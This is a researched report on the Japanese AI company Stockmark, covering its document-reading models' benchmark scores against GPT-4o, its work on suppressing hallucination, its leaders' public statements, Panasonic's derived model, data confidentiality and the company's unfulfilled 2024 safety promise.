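Stockmark called its second GENIAC project a document-reading model that suppresses hallucination. The evidence was again accuracy. NEDO reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a Japanese version of ChartQA, a test of reading charts, and on BusinessSlideVQA, a test that Stockmark built from Japanese companies' slides. Stockmark published these scores for the beta version:

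| Test | Questions | Stockmark-2-VL-100B beta | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese ChartQA, translated by Stockmark | 100 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| BusinessSlideVQA | 220 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| JDocQA, public-sector documents | 1,175 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The Stockmark model's lead over GPT-4o on charts is probably real. Its lead on slides is a tenth of a point, with GPT-4o itself as the judge. GPT-4o led by the same margin on JDocQA, the largest of the three tests and the only one Stockmark had no part in making. Overall, the two models seem to have been about equal, which was a good result for a small company in mid-2025.

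High scores on Japanese tests about images are no longer hard to reach. In *JAMMEval*, Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on seven sets of Japanese questions about images, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored over 90% on every set. For charts and tables, *HakushoBench* (2026) notes that models with only 3 billion parameters now score above 80% on JGraphQA, an earlier Japanese test.

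Sugiura and colleagues also found that many of JDocQA's original questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, some had wrong answers in the key, and some needed no image. After they repaired the benchmark, dropping about a quarter of its questions, the models' average rose from 42.5% to 68.8%. These faults affect how to read the JDocQA score of DocReasoner, Stockmark's March 2026 model. Featherless lists its accuracy as 0.31, which is low but higher than the scores of two Alibaba models of the same size. On BusinessSlideVQA, DocReasoner answered 170 of 220 questions correctly (77.27%), so it was still wrong on almost a quarter of the questions about ordinary business slides.

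Some of those errors start with misread characters. *Large Vision Language Modelへの文書画像内テキスト埋め込みの検証*, by Stockmark's 會田, 陳 and colleagues, reports that even models of GPT-4o's class have trouble reading small or decorative lettering, and that this leads to hallucination. The paper proposes giving the model the text stored inside a PDF along with the page image. That seems sensible, because the model can then copy a part number exactly instead of inferring it from the image.

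The July 2026 model has the most detailed results, and they are mixed. In *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*, Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's model to convert a page into structured data. On Stockmark's own test of 520 artificial pages, the trained model scored 87.67, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at 84.32 and Google's Gemma 4 at 81.42. Most of the lead came from formulas. It copied plain text less accurately than Qwen, with an error score of 0.17 against 0.12, where zero is perfect.

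The training also made the model worse at answering questions about documents. NVIDIA's original averaged 0.863 on three Japanese tests, and Stockmark's version averaged 0.825. This was another case of forgetting. Training only on page conversion lowered the average to 0.826. The researchers then used much the same remedy as in 2023 and mixed in questions and answers, which raised it to 0.844. A last stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, reversed that gain. On the repaired JDocQA, the finished model scored 0.784, well below Gemini 3 Pro, which is much more expensive to run.

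The reward in that last stage did little to discourage invented content, because it depended mainly on how much of the real page the model had found. If a page had one table and the model produced two, the extra table usually carried no separate penalty. For pictures, the reward depended on whether the model had written a description, not on whether the description was right. Chen and colleagues mention a penalty for extra elements as a possible improvement. It should be a high priority for a company whose main promise is to suppress hallucination.

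In 2026 Arima told GDEP that suppressing hallucination was still central to Stockmark's plans, that the matter was "not yet settled", and that the company would keep aiming for 100%. This is more cautious than the company's announcement of May 2024. The 100% goal also calls for a much larger test than Stockmark's 50 questions. A model that answered all 50 correctly could still be wrong on up to about 7% of similar questions, and it would take roughly 300 correct answers in a row to show an error rate below 1%.

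## What have Stockmark's leaders said about AI and its safety?

When Hayashi and Arima talk about the dangers of AI, they nearly always mean wrong answers. Since early 2024, Arima has treated hallucination as the main obstacle to using AI at work. Hayashi advises companies to build models on their own data, partly because of hallucination. In 2024, Stockmark promised broader safety work, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, but it has published no evidence of doing it.

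### Arima on hallucination, openness and creativity

In February 2024, Arima wrote in Stockmark's announcement of the 100-billion-parameter project that generative AI had improved faster than even experts had predicted. Arima called hallucination the last hard technical problem in putting it to use in society. The main example was manufacturing, where factories were already digitising shop-floor work and Arima wanted a reliable model to help with engineers' desk work and technical know-how as well.

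"Last" was too strong, because Stockmark also set out to solve stale knowledge in the same announcement, and its next two GENIAC projects dealt with documents that its text model couldn't read. Arima may have softened the claim by the closing event in September 2024, when METI quoted Arima as calling hallucination only one of the big issues for business use, though the remark was brief and in rough English.

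In Stockmark's May 2024 announcement, Arima hoped that publishing the model and the know-how behind it would help society move forward, and wanted to contribute more to the progress of humanity by putting the model to use. The second aim echoes the company's mission to "reinvent the mechanism of value creation and advance humanity". The announcement also gave another reason for openness, that more people would try a model they could use commercially.

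Stockmark says on the model's page, though, that it will not release the business web pages it collected for training. Competitors would probably want those pages most, but Stockmark may also be withholding them because of copyright.

Arima didn't mention that open release carries a safety risk, since Stockmark can't recall the model or see what people do with it. The added risk was probably small, because Meta had released a stronger open model, Llama 3, a month earlier.

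In 2026, Arima told GDEP that Stockmark's long-term aim was AI that can extend creativity, and that the company would keep working until people could completely trust the ideas AI produces. Stockmark had already started on this with the national research institute AIST. Washinmura's *Establishing AI Agent Technology Capable of Reliable Business Idea Generation* (2026) describes the joint project to develop an agent that comes up with business ideas on its own and turns them into feasible plans.

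Complete trust is an odd standard for an idea, because a plan to sell a new material to carmakers can have all its facts right and still lose money. Arima presumably wants the facts behind each idea to be sound, which would be a useful goal that Stockmark could test. Asking the agent for new ideas is also in some tension with the company's definition of hallucination, an answer that the training data can't justify, because a new idea has to go beyond the data. The agent will therefore need to show users which parts of an idea are facts and which are guesses.

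### Hayashi on companies' own data

Hayashi's public comments are fewer and mostly about customers' data. On 5 August 2024, Hayashi presented Stockmark's work to 15 potential customers at a GENIAC event. According to METI's *Aiming for a Positive Cycle in Japan's Generative AI Development and Utilization* (2024), Stockmark was building custom models with large manufacturers, and planned to combine general-purpose AI with specialised models and help companies organise their in-house data. METI's summary is only a rough guide to what Hayashi said, since it gets Hayashi's first name wrong and dates Stockmark's selection for GENIAC to November 2024, three months after the event.

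In a May 2026 video for the business news platform NewsPicks, Hayashi and Toshihiko Yasuda of AWS Japan discussed how to make generative AI useful in day-to-day work. According to Washinmura's *Stockmark CEO and AWS Japan Executive Discuss Turning Generative AI into On-Site* (2026), the barriers that prompted the discussion included generic answers that companies can't apply to their own operations. Stockmark sells custom models and AWS sells the computing power to run them, so both companies gain if customers agree that generic answers are a barrier.

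Hayashi's clearest statement accompanies an interview with two Panasonic managers, published by GENIAC (2026). Hayashi called it "essential" for companies to use their own data and build LLMs suited to their business, and cited Panasonic as a successful example.

### Panasonic-LLM-100b

Panasonic Holdings made this model by training Stockmark-100b further on its own product and technical information, then adjusting it for different parts of the business. Stockmark advised on the training.

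Panasonic's AI team was receiving about 100 requests a year from departments for help with AI. General models contained too little information about Panasonic's products, and the company worried about security. It couldn't afford to build a separate model for each business or to develop one entirely in-house, so it looked for a partner to help make one that the whole group could share. Panasonic already used Stockmark's Anews, and Stockmark's selection for GENIAC increased its confidence in the company.

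Hiroshi Kutsumi, the executive in charge of AI solutions, also argued that only about 20% of the world's data is open and that the rest is held inside companies, where general models can't reach it. Kutsumi gave no source. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how much useful text companies hold, because a lot of the world's data is video and sensor readings.

Kutsumi's original idea was that a smaller model trained only on accurate information and specialist knowledge would hallucinate less. The finished model, Stockmark-100b, is a poor test of that idea because it was neither small nor trained only on such text.

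The interview's one demonstration question asked for the name of Panasonic Electric Works' internet-connected service for managing apartment buildings. Panasonic-LLM-100b correctly answered "Mobakan". OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "AISEG2", which is a Panasonic controller for home energy use, apparently confusing the two products.

Kazuki Kozuka, who led the model's development, then claimed that hallucinations and refusals of this kind don't occur with Panasonic-LLM-100b because it has learned so much about Panasonic. One question, chosen by Panasonic, isn't enough to support that claim, and the managers gave no error rate. They also didn't compare the model with GPT-4o given access to Panasonic's product pages, which would be the most useful comparison. In Stockmark's tests, a GPT-4 Turbo preview answered more questions correctly when it had the right page. The demonstration is good evidence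 that a model needs Panasonic's information to answer questions about Panasonic, but a company can provide that information without training a model on it.

Kozuka counted both refusals and hallucinations as faults. In May 2024, however, Stockmark had advertised "I don't know" answers as a strength of Stockmark-100b. Such answers are annoying when the model should be able to answer the question, but they are safer than a confident guess for a worker repairing a factory machine.

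Kutsumi recommended general-purpose models such as ChatGPT for broad uses and Panasonic's own model for the company's business operations, saying, "We are not rejecting general-purpose LLMs." This position is more moderate than Hayashi's word "essential" and better supported by the evidence. It also fits the plan Hayashi presented in August 2024 to combine both kinds of model.

Kutsumi said that not using AI was now a greater risk than using it, and that companies perhaps shouldn't focus only on return on investment. Panasonic was trying out the model in departments and factories, but neither manager said how much time or money it had saved. Those figures would help another company decide whether to follow Hayashi's advice.

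The interview is dated 20 August 2026 but is almost certainly older. Kutsumi talks about 2025 as still to come, and GENIAC (2026) put the same August 2026 date on a report of an event held in January 2025. GENIAC probably moved the pages to a new website in August 2026, and the interview most likely took place in the second half of 2024.

It is also uncertain when the project started. According to the interview, it began in March 2024, but NEDO says the collaboration began in July. Kutsumi said the "outstanding" performance of Stockmark-100b was one reason for choosing Stockmark, but the model didn't come out until May. Perhaps the companies began talking in March and made a formal agreement in July.

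### Keeping company data private

Stockmark's customers also worry about confidentiality. Arima told the audience in September 2024 that Stockmark-100b could learn companies' confidential information. In its May 2024 announcement, Stockmark cited its AI platform's high security as a reason to bring internal documents into Anews, but didn't explain what made the platform secure.

Some companies now allow their data to be used only on their own premises. Arima expects demand for on-premises use to grow. NVIDIA's representative told GDEP that the software Stockmark uses runs the same way on a customer's machines as in the cloud, so Stockmark can offer both.

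Running a model on the premises keeps documents inside the company, but it doesn't control which employees see the contents. With RAG, the system can check whether an employee is allowed to open a document before giving it to the model, and the company can later delete the document. Training mixes the contents into the model's parameters, where there are no permissions to check. Anyone who can use the model might be able to extract the information, and removing it is difficult. Panasonic wanted to share knowledge across the group, but presumably not to let every employee see personnel files or plans for unreleased products. Neither manager described any access rules.

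The problem is harder in Stockmark's 2026 project with 16 large companies, because two of them, Sumitomo Chemical and Teijin, make advanced materials. Even an artificial training example can contain a real temperature or recipe, and a shared model trained on that example could reveal the detail to a rival. Stockmark could avoid this by training a separate model for each company, but that would cost more. Arima didn't tell GDEP which approach Stockmark would take.

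### The 2024 promise on safety

In a two-sentence ethics statement at the end of *Pretraining and Updates of Domain-Specific LLM*, Arima and three co-authors wrote that Stockmark-13b was still at an early stage, that its output had "not yet been adjusted to align with safety considerations", and that they would make adjustments in the future. Safety work on a language model usually includes training it to refuse requests for help with crime, avoid biased or abusive answers and protect people's private information, then testing whether the training worked.

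The model was already public by then. Japanese research groups often attached similar notices to their models at the time, so the statement may have been routine wording. It was still a promise, and the published information about later models gives little sign that Stockmark kept it:

| Model | Published information on safety | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Stockmark-100b, May 2024 | None | MIT |
| Stockmark-2-100B beta, 2025 | A general note that evaluation continues | MIT |
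| Stockmark-2-VL-100B beta, 2025 | Not fully adjusted to social norms, ethical standards and law | Qwen |
| Stockmark-2-100B, September 2025 | None from Stockmark, general advice from NVIDIA | MIT |
| DocReasoner, March 2026 | None in Featherless's summary | Apache 2.0 |

The best evidence is the notice on the document reader. In it, Stockmark warned in 2025 that it had not fully calibrated the beta to comply with social norms, ethical standards and the law. "Not fully" could mean that it had done some of this work, but it didn't describe any.

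The page for the instruction-tuned version of Stockmark-100b covers accuracy, general ability and speed, but not safety training. Omi wrote that the Stockmark-2-100B beta was still undergoing "improvements and evaluations", but didn't mention safety. On its page for the final version, Stockmark reports better instruction following and a higher benchmark score. Without other training, better instruction following can make a model more willing to follow harmful instructions. NVIDIA adds standard advice to use the final version lawfully and watch for bias. Featherless wrote only a short summary of DocReasoner, so the lack of safety information there is weak evidence.

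None of these pages includes a refusal test, in which testers send a model harmful requests and count how many it declines. They also don't list forbidden uses, and the MIT and Apache licences don't restrict how people use a model.

Some of the models may refuse harmful requests anyway. Alibaba trains its chat models to refuse them, and Stockmark built DocReasoner on one of those models and used another to write training examples for the Stockmark-2-100B beta. But researchers at Princeton and elsewhere showed in 2023 that further training can weaken a model's refusals, even when the new examples are harmless. Stockmark would have to test its models to find out whether they still refuse. This might not take much work, because the Japanese research group LLM-jp published AnswerCarefully, a set of risky questions with safe answers, in 2024.

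Stockmark has therefore not shown that it kept the promise, and it evidently hadn't finished work on its document reader when it released the beta. For most customers, this is probably less urgent than accuracy. Engineers searching for patents seldom ask for anything dangerous, and a criminal could pick a stronger open model. A more likely harm is a false accusation against a real company or person in a Stockmark model's answer about business news.

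Japanese web searches found no statement by Hayashi or Arima on AI regulation, deliberate misuse, loss of control over AI, or Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024. Either of them may have discussed these subjects in a talk or interview that the searches missed, and the lack of a statement is not evidence of what they think.
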